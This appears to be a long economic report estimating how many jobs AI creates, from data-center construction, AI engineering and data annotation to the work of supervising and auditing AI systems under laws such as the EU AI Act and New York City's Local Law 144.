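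Results also depend on whether a study covers firms, industries, regions or whole countries. A study of firms or industries misses jobs that appear elsewhere in the economy, and a study of one region misses jobs that appear in another. Only 45 of the 127 studies used data for whole countries, which cover all jobs but also reflect everything else that changed at the same time. The review ends in early 2021, so it contains no studies of generative AI.

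### What history can and can't prove

Large-scale automation does not necessarily leave people without work. Machines replaced most hand spinning, hand weaving and manual switching of local telephone calls without causing permanent mass unemployment. But an industry can grow quickly and adopt much better machines while its workers become poorer for decades, as happened to the weavers.

Long-run employment totals are weaker evidence that technology creates jobs, because so much else changed. Population growth alone would have raised the number of jobs. Working hours also fell, and if a work year shrinks from 3,000 hours to 1,800, the same amount of work employs two thirds more people. Young people stayed in school longer, so fewer of them needed jobs. American women born in 1925 had almost three more years of schooling than those born in 1890. Governments came to pay for much of health care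 and education, which now employ millions of people.

Researchers have convincing comparisons for single occupations and regions, but mostly before-and-after figures for whole economies, because nobody can observe Britain without the power loom or the United States without computers. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without dial telephones at the same date, which removes the effect of nationwide changes such as longer schooling. But a comparison between cities can't measure the effect on the country as a whole.

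There are also few comparable cases. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples of technologies that changed most of the economy, and employment eventually grew after all three. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for forecasting from a few trials, gives a (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent, chance that a fourth will turn out the same way. The formula assumes that the fourth case resembles the others. Economists who doubt that assumption cite working horses, which were not put to other work after tractors replaced them.

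Workers displaced by earlier technologies, or the generation after them, usually moved into similar work that machines couldn't yet do. Many hand spinners turned to weaving, and young women who might have become telephone operators learned to type. Dial switching threatened only the operators, who made up about the same share of working women as cashiers or customer-service workers do of all US workers today. It didn't affect typists and waitresses, whose jobs were still growing. AI can already do some of the tasks of operators, typists and bookkeepers at the same time, so a customer-service agent who loses her job to it may find that the office jobs she would have moved to are shrinking too.

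## How many jobs does building AI create?

Spending on AI creates jobs for electricians, makers of electrical transformers, engineers and annotators who grade models' answers, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive. In September 2026 The Economist estimated that AI had created about 1 million jobs in the United States, or roughly 0.6 percent of national employment.

Nearly all of that million comes from 320,000 jobs in industries that build and equip data centers and 730,000 in professions close to AI. The magazine estimated both figures by measuring how much faster these industries and professions grew than a benchmark and attributing most of the difference to AI, so neither is a count of people who work on AI.

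### What "above trend" means

The calculation behind both figures is

jobs above trend = employment now − employment then × (1 + benchmark growth)

The 320,000 figure covers five industries, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, and the benchmark is the overall growth of construction and manufacturing since 2023. The 730,000 figure covers engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, and the benchmark is the growth of all professional employment since 2022.

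The answer depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose a group of professions employed 6 million people in 2022 and 6.9 million four years later:

| Benchmark | Expected employment | Jobs above trend |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 6.00 million | 900,000 |
| All professional jobs, up 3% in four years | 6.18 million | 720,000 |
| The group's own earlier growth, 2.5% a year | 6.62 million | 280,000 |
| The group's own earlier growth, 4% a year | 7.02 million | −120,000 |

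These numbers are hypothetical, but real estimates have the same problem. Software developers and data scientists were growing faster than other professions long before ChatGPT, so comparing them with all professionals attributes some growth to AI that would probably have happened anyway. Using the group's own past growth isn't clearly better, because technology companies hired unusually fast during the pandemic, and a trend that includes those years may overstate how much the group would have grown without AI.

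AI can also change the benchmark. If it led employers to cut 1 percent of professional jobs in general, the benchmark would fall by a point, and the group in the table would have about 60,000 more "above trend" jobs even if it hired no one. A causal estimate needs a comparison group that AI doesn't affect, so professional workers are a poor choice.

The Economist concedes that grid upgrades and other factory building account for some of the 320,000, and that AI didn't create every one of the 730,000. Cheaper software, rather than the building of AI, may have created some of the extra developer jobs. The two figures also overlap, so adding them can count some people twice. An electrical engineer at a transformer factory, for example, belongs to one of the professions and probably to one of the industries.

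### Other ways to count

LinkedIn, which counts jobs by their titles, estimates that US employers created about 640,000 AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025 and, separately, nearly half a million data-center jobs.

These may not all be jobs. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* describes the 640,000 as job postings. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) calls its worldwide total of 1.3 million "job opportunities" in one place and jobs created in another. One posting can lead to ten hires or none, and many hires replace someone who left. LinkedIn's report claims that these roles didn't exist five years ago, but people were labeling images for AI researchers well before that.

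Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, estimates how many jobs wouldn't exist without AI, including jobs at companies built around AI and AI-specific roles elsewhere. The Economist reports his preliminary estimate as roughly 1 percent of professional jobs, or about a million positions. Those figures imply 100 million professional jobs, well over half of all US employment, so either his definition of "professional" is very broad or the figures are heavily rounded. He relies mostly on LinkedIn career histories, so his estimate is not an independent check on LinkedIn's.

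The United States had 519,000 AI developers in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of employment, according to the most careful count, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers trained a program to recognize job ads for people who design, train or deploy AI systems, leaving out jobs that only use AI. They then multiplied the share of such ads in each occupation by the number of people working in it. The center's older method, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million.

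Their method may still overstate the number, since there are more ads per existing worker in fast-growing roles. It also shows why counting whole occupations is crude. Since 2010, only 52 percent of ads for data scientists have been for AI development, but The Economist's professional figure includes all data scientists.

| Who counted | What the number covers | US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Growth above trend in five industries since 2023 | 320,000 |
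| The Economist | Growth above trend in four kinds of profession since 2022 | 730,000 |
| LinkedIn | New AI-specific jobs or postings, 2023–2025 | 640,000 |
| LinkedIn | New data-center jobs, 2023–2025 | nearly 500,000 |
| Burning Glass Institute | All existing jobs that depend on AI | about 1 million |
| Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita | All AI developers, March 2026 | 519,000 |

These numbers shouldn't be added together, because one person, such as an AI engineer at a start-up, could appear in four of the six rows. Some rows also count everyone who holds a job now, while others count only the jobs added since 2022 or 2023. All of them measure gross job creation, because they don't account for what the same people would otherwise be doing.

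LinkedIn also gains if employers and workers believe that AI is creating jobs quickly. It sells recruiting and training services, and it belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI and builds data centers. In its report, LinkedIn recommends its own courses before presenting any data. These interests don't mean that its counts are wrong.

### Building a data center and running one

Building a data center takes electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists. Factory workers elsewhere make the transformers and other electrical equipment, and grid engineers connect the site to the power supply. Once the center opens, it needs network technicians, maintenance workers, cybersecurity staff and guards.

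Data centers employ far fewer people after they open than during construction. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) gives the example of Meta's $10 billion data center in El Paso, Texas. Meta expects more than 4,000 people to work on the site at the peak of construction and more than 300 to run it afterwards. That is over $30 million of investment for each permanent job.

Peak employment overstates how much work construction provides, because most builders aren't there for the whole project. Permanent jobs also last much longer, so a fairer comparison uses job-years, where one job-year is one person working for one year. Suppose the El Paso site employs an average of 2,000 people during four years of construction, or 8,000 job-years. The 300 permanent staff would need almost 27 years to do as much work.

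Amazon promises 750 full-time jobs and 2,250 construction jobs in northwest Louisiana. It also claims that its data centers supported more than 270,000 US jobs last year, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Companies and local governments often get such totals from input-output models, which trace spending from one business to the next. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* points out that these models estimate gross effects. They count every data center job as a new job for the region, even if the technician left another local employer to take it.

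LinkedIn's half a million data-center jobs therefore can't all be in the buildings. Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that opposes new data centers, estimates that as few as 23,000 Americans held a permanent data-center job in 2024. It applied Virginia's staffing rate, about 1.5 jobs per megawatt of capacity, to the whole country. LinkedIn's count is worldwide and includes jobs away from the site, with software engineers among the common hires.

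Even 1.5 jobs per megawatt may be too high for the newest sites. At that rate, the 2 gigawatts that Microsoft plans to add in Pecos, Texas, would need 3,000 permanent staff, but Microsoft expects only hundreds.

### Do the surrounding towns gain jobs?

Companies build data centers in places with cheap land, power and fiber-optic cable, and often in places whose economies are already growing. A county with a data center may therefore outgrow its neighbors for reasons unrelated to the data center.

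Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes their results, which come from about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. After a county's first large data center opened, employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over a decade. But the sector is so small that this comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

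The comparison covers only 52 projects, and a company may cancel a project because the local economy is getting worse, which would exaggerate the job gains where projects went ahead. The results have also changed a lot. In a May 2026 draft of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) compared each county with a weighted mix of others, using about 770 facilities, and found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent. In a county with 100,000 private-sector jobs, that would be 4,000 to 5,000 more jobs instead of 100 to 200.

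Evidence from Texas gives little support for the higher estimate. Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, followed the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 and found negligible long-term gains. Construction employment briefly grew faster, and data centers didn't attract clusters of other technology employers. Texas's tax breaks for data centers are projected to cost $9 billion by 2030.

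Studies with other comparison groups find larger job gains. According to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng estimate that employment in a county rises by about 3.5 percent on average when a data center opens, but they find no measurable gains outside metropolitan areas. Rural counties lack the contractors and suppliers that would pick up the extra business. Researchers at the MIT Center for Real Estate studied 1,584 data centers and found about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt, most of which appeared after three to five years, as Corbett (2026) reports in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*.

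Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to remove the effect of companies choosing where to build. They predicted each county's data-center growth from its distance to long-distance fiber lines and its college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. Where data-center revenue grew by a factor of about 2.7, employment was 3.9 percent higher by 2020. But counties with many college students in 1980 may have prospered later for other reasons. Comparing only counties within the same state reduced the gain to 2.6 percent, which could be due to chance. The effect on construction employment was more than eight times as large over the first ten years as over 25 years.

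These studies all use data that end between 2020 and 2024, so they include few of the giant AI campuses now being built. The larger sites employ more construction workers, but the staffing plans in El Paso and Pecos give no reason to expect many more permanent jobs per dollar spent.

### What data-center workers earn

The pay gains for electricians and technicians are clearer than the job gains for towns. On the job site Indeed, advertised pay for hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centers is 42 percent higher than for similar jobs elsewhere, or about $10 an hour more (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). For salaried jobs, the premium is 12 percent. Some of the difference may reflect remote sites or harder work, so it doesn't show that the same person would earn 42 percent more by switching to a data center job.

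Data center jobs are still rare. About 6 in every 1,000 US postings on Indeed mention data centers, up from 2 in 1,000 in May 2023, and some mention them only in passing. The ten largest technology companies account for 71 percent of these postings. About a quarter of the openings are for installation and maintenance workers, who earn less than software engineers even with the pay premium.

Official wage figures show the same shortage. In the year to June, average hourly earnings rose more than 13 percent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and nearly 8 percent among electrical contractors. When an economist from the industry's trade association asked the head of a transformer factory what help she needed, she asked him to run one of the production lines.

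This is consistent with Bahar and Wright's finding that local wages didn't change. Electricians can earn much more while the average worker in the county earns the same, and some of the electricians live somewhere else.

### Engineers and annotators

AI engineers build and run AI products, test them and fit them into a company's work. They account for about 75,000 (12 percent) of the 640,000 US jobs or postings in LinkedIn's count. Technology companies hire the most, followed by financial firms.

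The companies that train large AI models are growing fast but are small. LinkedIn puts their median workforce at 800 and the average at 2,400, because a few firms are much larger than the rest. Employment at these companies rose 92 percent in a year, or by an average of about 1,150 people per company. The largest technology companies, which average 128,000 employees, grew by only 8 percent but added about 9,500 people per company. Many of those people don't work on AI. Digital Today reports that a small number of firms do most AI hiring.

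Data annotators hold 774,000 of the 1.3 million AI jobs in LinkedIn's worldwide figures, or about three fifths. They label the examples that models learn from and judge the models' answers, for instance by choosing the better of two replies. LinkedIn describes all 1.3 million jobs as "highly skilled," but Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) gives a median advertised salary in the United States of $51,000 for annotators, compared with $223,000 for a "member of technical staff," a common title for engineers and researchers at AI labs.

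The $51,000 figure probably overstates what annotators earn, because it comes from job listings. Many annotators are contractors who work through online platforms for an hourly or per-task fee, often with no guarantee of more work. LinkedIn's hiring figures come from users' profiles, so a student who rates chatbot answers on a few evenings can look the same as a full-time employee. The 774,000 annotators counted could therefore represent far fewer full-time jobs.

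AI already does part of this work. For example, the Georgetown researchers needed labeled job ads to train their own program. Experts labeled 1,023 ads by hand, about 2 percent of the total. The researchers labeled the other 50,000 with more than 60 rules they had written, some of which used judgments from OpenAI's and Google's models. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on another model's judgments of which answers are better or less harmful.

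Developers could still want many more labels as labels get cheaper, and the number of annotators grew quickly through 2025. But the remaining annotators will need to judge what models can't, such as whether a difficult legal memo is correct, and each improvement in the models removes some of that work too. Amodei's objection that AI will also be good at the new jobs is therefore easier to observe in annotation than in any other new occupation.

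### Where the money goes

Goldman Sachs calculates that annual spending on chips, servers, data centers, cooling and power for AI is about $500 billion higher than in 2022. If each of The Economist's 320,000 infrastructure jobs cost an employer $100,000 a year, the total would be $32 billion, or about 6 percent of the extra spending. The share that goes to US workers is higher, since this calculation leaves out chip designers, truck drivers and many suppliers, but most of the money evidently doesn't go to people on building sites.

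A typical data center spent 73 percent of its initial budget on computer equipment, 21 percent on the building and 6 percent on land, according to the US Chamber of Commerce (2025). It then spent $2.8 million a year on staff and $7.4 million on power. The figures are for a $215 million center from before the AI boom, and AI chips have probably pushed the equipment share higher.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. If four fifths of the equipment were imported, $58 of every $100 spent on such a center would pay for imports. Some of that money would come back to the United States as profit and engineers' salaries at chip designers like Nvidia. The building itself has to be put up on site, by workers who pour the concrete and pull the cable. OpenAI (2025) estimates that a 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $100 billion and involve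 roughly 14,000 construction jobs, or one for every $7 million.

The spending also draws workers away from other projects. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in August, so few electricians were idle, and rapidly rising pay suggests that employers are competing for the same people. If a data center outbids a hospital for electricians, The Economist's method would show more jobs in electrical contracting even though the hospital's project is delayed. Lightcast, a labor-market data company, warns local officials about this risk. Panelists at Brookings found it hard to separate the jobs that data centers create from workers changing jobs within construction and information technology.

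Higher pay can bring new people into the trades, but training an electrician takes years. In the meantime, the AI construction boom will probably do more to raise electricians' wages and change what they build than to raise the total number of Americans with jobs. The same spending would create more jobs on balance in a recession, when many builders are out of work.

### If investment slows

Construction employment depends on how much companies are building, not on how many data centers exist. US spending on data-center construction recently reached an annual rate of more than $75 billion, nearly 60 percent higher than a year earlier. If spending stayed at that rate, data-center construction would stop adding jobs. If it fell back to last year's level, more than a third of the construction work would disappear, even if every finished data center kept running.

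Such a fall could happen if investors lose confidence in AI's profits or if communities and lawmakers block data centers. More than 100 communities have passed moratoriums on them, and a bill in Congress would pause all large new AI data centers until lawmakers agree on safety, labor and environmental rules.

If spending on AI fell, electricians could move to other construction, and the grid would still need upgrading, so their prospects are better than those of workers in most declining industries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects utilities to grow faster than any other large sector through 2035, though that forecast also depends on demand from data centers. Engineers at young AI companies are more exposed because investors pay much of their salaries, but other employers want their skills. Contract annotators would probably lose work first, since a developer that trains fewer models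 needs fewer labels and can stop sending tasks.

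## How many people are needed to operate and audit AI systems?

Demand for people to operate and audit AI systems depends on how many systems are in use and how often they fail, whereas demand for people to build them depends on investment. Operating a system means fitting it to a business, setting its tasks, reviewing its output and stepping in when it goes wrong. Auditing means checking it independently or to meet a legal requirement.

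### What operators do

Before an AI agent can review contracts for a law office, somebody has to connect it to the office's files, write down which clauses the partners consider unusual, and test it on old contracts. AI developers employ "forward-deployed engineers" to do this for customers. Some companies have also appointed a head of AI, who decides where to use the technology. According to LinkedIn figures quoted on Noahpinion, postings for heads of AI, directors of AI and AI engineers have roughly doubled since 2023–24, although some of these roles barely existed before.

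Day-to-day supervision usually falls to people who already work at the company. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that professional and technical workers increasingly oversee work they used to do by hand. Some companies used AI to clear backlogs of simple tasks that kept people from more valuable work. Others used it to predict what in-house experts would say about a document, based on their past writing, or to help novices work as if they had more experience. In each case, an employee has to judge the AI's output.

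The researchers compare this work to that of airline pilots and power-plant operators, who have supervised automated systems for decades. People who run nuclear plants have intense, interesting and well-paid work, while people who tend factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. Reviewing AI output can mean reading one dull draft after another or working out why a system gave a strange answer. The MIT researchers found that companies in similar positions chose very different arrangements, so managers have some control over which kind of job they create.

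Job statistics will miss most of the work of operating and auditing AI systems, because a paralegal who now checks an AI agent's contracts is still counted as a paralegal. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, identify 17 emerging occupations in AI governance, AI operations and work alongside AI, but their list doesn't show how many people work in each one.

### What clients pay freelancers to do

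Freelance marketplaces show changes in demand sooner than payrolls do, because a client can post a small project without creating a permanent job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares freelance job postings on Upwork with what people do on ChatGPT. It counts a posting as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving something an AI made.

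Clients offered 52 percent more for AI-related fixed-price projects than for other projects in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, AI-related work paid only about 1.5 percent more per hour, but freelancers worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Together, these differences imply 43 percent more pay per contract over that period (1.41 × 1.015 = 1.43), so most of the increase in fixed-price budgets probably reflects bigger projects rather than higher hourly pay.

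Between 2023 and 2025, clients' AI-related postings shifted toward video production, marketing automation and connecting AI models to existing software. Building chatbots and machine-learning models remained the largest category, but its share fell from 21.8 to 17.8 percent. Earlier research by Upwork found growing demand for people who supervise, review and correct AI output, while simple jobs running an AI tool became more common but paid less.

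These projects seem mainly to recombine existing tasks rather than involve new ones. Chin and her colleagues looked for pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Such pairs made up 8.4 percent of pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 percent in others. In nearly 99 percent of the rare pairs in AI-related postings, both tasks had been common on their own. However, the researchers sorted all postings with one fixed list of tasks, which makes new tasks harder to spot.

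The data also can't show that AI added freelance work overall. Postings on Upwork fell between early 2023 and early 2025, and postings for content writing, which people often do with ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast. Clients who want AI may also have had larger projects to begin with. OpenAI and Upwork produced the study, and both would benefit if AI led clients to buy more work.

### The arithmetic of review

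Suppose a contract takes a lawyer 10 hours to write by hand. An AI agent can write it instead, but the lawyer needs 1 hour to specify what she wants and check the result. One contract in five is so bad that she has to write it again herself. On average, each accepted contract then takes

1 + (1/5 × 10) = 3 hours.

If clients order the same number of contracts as before, the office needs 70 percent fewer lawyer hours. To keep total hours the same, clients would have to order 10 / 3 = 3.3 times as many contracts. If only one contract in twenty fails, each accepted contract takes 1.5 hours, and clients would have to order 6.7 times as many.

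| Contracts that fail | Hours per accepted contract | Contracts needed to keep total hours the same | Share of hours spent specifying and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6.0 | 1.7 times as many | 17% |
| 1 in 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 times as many | 33% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 | 6.7 times as many | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 9.1 times as many | 91% |

Supervising AI can look like a growing field while it employs fewer people, as the last column shows. As agents become more reliable, people spend a larger share of their remaining hours specifying and checking work, because less of it needs redoing. An office that had let most of its lawyers go could truthfully report that the rest spend nine tenths of their time supervising AI.

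Checking may also get faster. If the agent marks the clauses it is unsure about, the lawyer needs only 15 minutes to check each contract, and the agent fails on one contract in a hundred, the lawyer's average time per contract falls to 0.35 hours. Clients would then have to want almost 29 times as many contracts for lawyers to work as many hours as before.

Sales can increase a lot when prices fall this much. If lawyers' time is the only cost and the office passes on all its savings, the break-even price elasticity is still 1, as it was for wills. At 3 hours per contract, the price falls by 70 percent, and total hours rise by 83 percent with an elasticity of 1.5 or fall by 45 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. At 1.5 hours per contract, the price falls by 85 percent, and the same elasticities give a rise of 158 percent or a fall of 61 percent. More reliable agents therefore increase the size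 of the effect in either direction. But few products stay at an elasticity of 1.5 after their price has fallen by 85 percent, as the history of cotton cloth shows, and the office also has to pay for rent and AI.

### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxis are a good test of this arithmetic because their operators have replaced drivers with software and a small number of human helpers. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. When a car can't interpret a situation, it sends the assistants a question, and its software can accept or reject the answer. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

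Keeping 70 Waymo remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 300 full-time employees. At 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of assistance per ride. If a taxi driver completes two rides an hour, the same rides would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 full-time drivers. On that assumption, Waymo would have to provide about 17 times as many rides for its remote assistants to work as many hours as those drivers would.

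This leaves out the depot workers who clean, update and recover the cars. Waymo doesn't say how many there are, but they could be a large part of the total. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, once had 1.5 support workers per car, who stepped in every few kilometers, according to *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). At that ratio, Waymo's fleet would need 4,500 people, almost as many as the drivers. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Cruise's covers a wider range of staff and Waymo's counts only people on duty. But some of the gap is probably because Waymo's cars now rarely need help.

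Seven autonomous-vehicle companies refused to disclose how often people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), so nobody outside the companies can check. The same investigation found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad, and Waymo has said it has staff in the Philippines. Remote supervision can therefore create jobs in a different country from the one where drivers lose them.

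In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman thinks the industry keeps wrongly expecting remote assistants to disappear "any month now." This supports the view that some human work will last, but it is little evidence of how much, because a company can keep its assistants for years while each one covers more and more cars.

### Checks that the law requires

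Laws can create work checking AI even where a company would rather not pay for it. The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or control medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and companies that use them must assign trained staff to do so. Before a system goes on sale, it must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers carry out this assessment themselves for most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, which limits the work the rule creates for independent auditors.

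An amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the compliance deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new deadline for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices is August 2, 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Few companies have therefore had to hire anyone under these rules yet.

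The number of people needed to oversee an AI system depends on the form of oversight. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes four forms. A person may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, for example when an agency refuses somebody a benefit. A person may review decisions afterwards, as with a rejected credit-card application. Someone may watch the system as it runs and be able to stop it. Or designers may build in limits, so that a driverless car, for example, won't operate in thick fog.

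Suppose an agency's AI proposes to refuse 100,000 benefit claims a year, and each one takes an official 15 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time jobs. If officials review only the 5 percent of refusals that people contest, the work takes less than one full-time job. Limits built into the system need almost no labor once designers have finished them.

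The Commission's researchers assumed that overseeing a typical €170,000 system would take a tenth of a data scientist's time, at €6,400 a year. Software and staff training bring the total to €7,764, or about 5 percent of the system's cost. The researchers called the estimate uncertain because nobody yet knew what kind of oversight the law would accept.

Official forecasts for the whole EU imply few jobs. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. If all of that money went to staff at the €64,000 a year implied by the oversight estimate, it would pay for 1,600 to 7,800 people. Verifying that systems comply could cost about as much again. Each member state would need 1 to 25 officials to supervise the rules, or at most 675 across all 27 countries.

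These forecasts predate the boom in generative AI, so they may be far too low. But even if compliance and verification cost ten times the highest forecast, that spending would pay for about 160,000 jobs, less than 0.1 percent of the EU's roughly 200 million workers.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits than almost anywhere else. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has forbidden employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favors candidates of different sexes and races. These audits create little work because they consist mainly of calculations on existing data, and under some conditions several employers can rely on the same audit.

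In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

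An employer that expects no inspection has little reason to pay an auditor, so the number of audit jobs depends on enforcement as well as on the law. Some places have chosen rules that need fewer auditors. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer can comply with a notice requirement by sending a standard letter.

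### How big is the auditing industry?

The most detailed official estimate comes from the UK government and covers "AI assurance," which means measuring and reporting on whether AI systems can be trusted. The services range from bias audits and security tests to advice and training. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms sold these services, employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialized in assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, so many of the people counted work for companies that also build AI.

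| United Kingdom | People |
|---|---|
| AI assurance, 2024 | 12,572 |
| All AI companies, 2024 | 86,139 |
| Cybersecurity companies, 2026 report | 69,600 |
| Members of accountancy bodies, including Ireland | about 400,000 |
| All workers | about 34 million |

About 1 in 2,700 British workers has a job in AI assurance. Some of them are probably also counted in the total for AI companies, which comes from DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. Accountancy bodies have about thirty times as many members as there are AI assurance workers, although only a minority of accountants audit companies' accounts.

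Financial auditing shows how large an auditing profession can become when the law requires audits. American companies that sell shares to the public have needed independent audits since the 1930s. The United States now has about 1.5 million accountants and auditors, a little under 1 percent of its workforce. Most of them prepare accounts, handle taxes or advise managers rather than audit, so AI auditing would employ well under 1 percent of workers even if it grew as large as financial auditing.

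The UK government expects its AI assurance industry to grow quickly. It estimated in 2024 that the industry could add £6.53 billion to the economy by 2035 if growth continued at its recent pace. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the estimate to £18.8 billion if companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI. If each worker still added about £80,000, as in 2024, those figures would imply 81,000 and 234,000 jobs, or 0.2 and 0.7 percent of the workforce.

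Cybersecurity suggests that employment in AI assurance will grow more slowly than output. Over the past year, value added in the UK's cybersecurity industry rose by 17 percent, but employment rose by only 3 percent, the slowest growth since the series began in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK*. If value added per worker in AI assurance rose by 10 percent a year until 2035, the two forecasts would imply about 28,000 and 82,000 jobs.

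The AI assurance industry also lacks qualified people and agreed standards. British firms struggle to find staff who know both machine learning and the law, and no certificate comes from a body approved by the national accreditation service. Companies that buy assurance mostly want to protect their reputations. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, now chairs a group that is trying to set up a recognized profession, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

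### Will people keep the checking jobs?

The work of overseeing AI systems may last partly because somebody has to answer for mistakes. A client can sue a law office, and a regulator can punish a lawyer, but neither can usefully punish software. Companies will therefore want a person to approve important decisions, and courts and insurers may insist on it. But approval needn't take much time, so one partner could sign 50 contracts a day instead of five and be responsible for all of them.

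Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that AI would have to act much more independently before it could replace people on a large scale, and that this would make it less reliable from a human point of view. He predicts that people will always have jobs keeping agents on track. He is probably right that each agent will need more watching as it gets more freedom, because an agent that works alone for a week can go further wrong than a chatbot that answers one question.

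Employment, however, depends on how much supervision each unit of output needs. Suppose one agent does work that would take a person 10 hours and needs 1 hour of supervision, while a more independent agent does 100 hours' worth and needs 4. The second agent needs four times as much supervision but does ten times as much work, so supervision falls from 10 percent to 4 percent of the time people would have needed to do the work themselves. At Anthropic, agents already work many more hours than the employees who supervise them.

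People are also bad at finding rare errors. Airport screeners and others who search for rare things miss a larger share of them than people who search for common things, and workers who rarely see a machine fail start to trust it too much. The Commission's researchers call this excessive trust automation bias and expect companies to spend money on preventing it.

Poor checking weakens an employer's reason to pay for it. Suppose a lawyer's hour of review costs $100, and she catches 90 percent of failures when they are common but only 50 percent when they are rare. Reviewing a contract is worth the cost only if

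failure rate × share of failures caught × loss from a missed failure > $100.

| Contracts that fail | Failures the reviewer catches | Failures missed per 1,000 contracts | Smallest loss that justifies the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 90% | 20 | about $560 |
| 1 in 20 | 70% | 15 | about $2,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 5 | $20,000 |

The catch rates are hypothetical, but the pattern holds for any rates that fall as failures get rarer. On these figures, an office with a very reliable agent would still have a lawyer read every merger agreement, where one bad clause can cost millions. It would read one in ten routine leases, or none. Review jobs are therefore likely to last longest in medicine, aviation and large financial deals, where mistakes can do serious harm.

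AI can also check the work of other AI systems. A second model can compare a contract with the client's instructions and look up every citation without getting tired. The Commission's cost estimate includes software, possibly AI, that monitors systems for unusual behavior. If an agent fails on one contract in twenty and a second model catches 80 percent of the failures, one bad contract in a hundred gets through. But two models with similar training may miss the same errors. If the second model catches only 40 percent, three bad contracts in a hundred get through, so a human reader would have three times as many to catch. Human reviewers also make mistakes. US investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

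*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models how a company divides a task between people and AI to minimize its costs, including the cost of risk. The company gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, and the task is shared only if the costs are equal or a rule requires a minimum human share. The model leaves out the main reason to pair people with AI, which is that they might do better together than either could alone. It implies that if AI becomes cheaper than people at checking, human checking will survive mainly where the law requires it. The EU has already postponed such rules, and New York has barely enforced its own.

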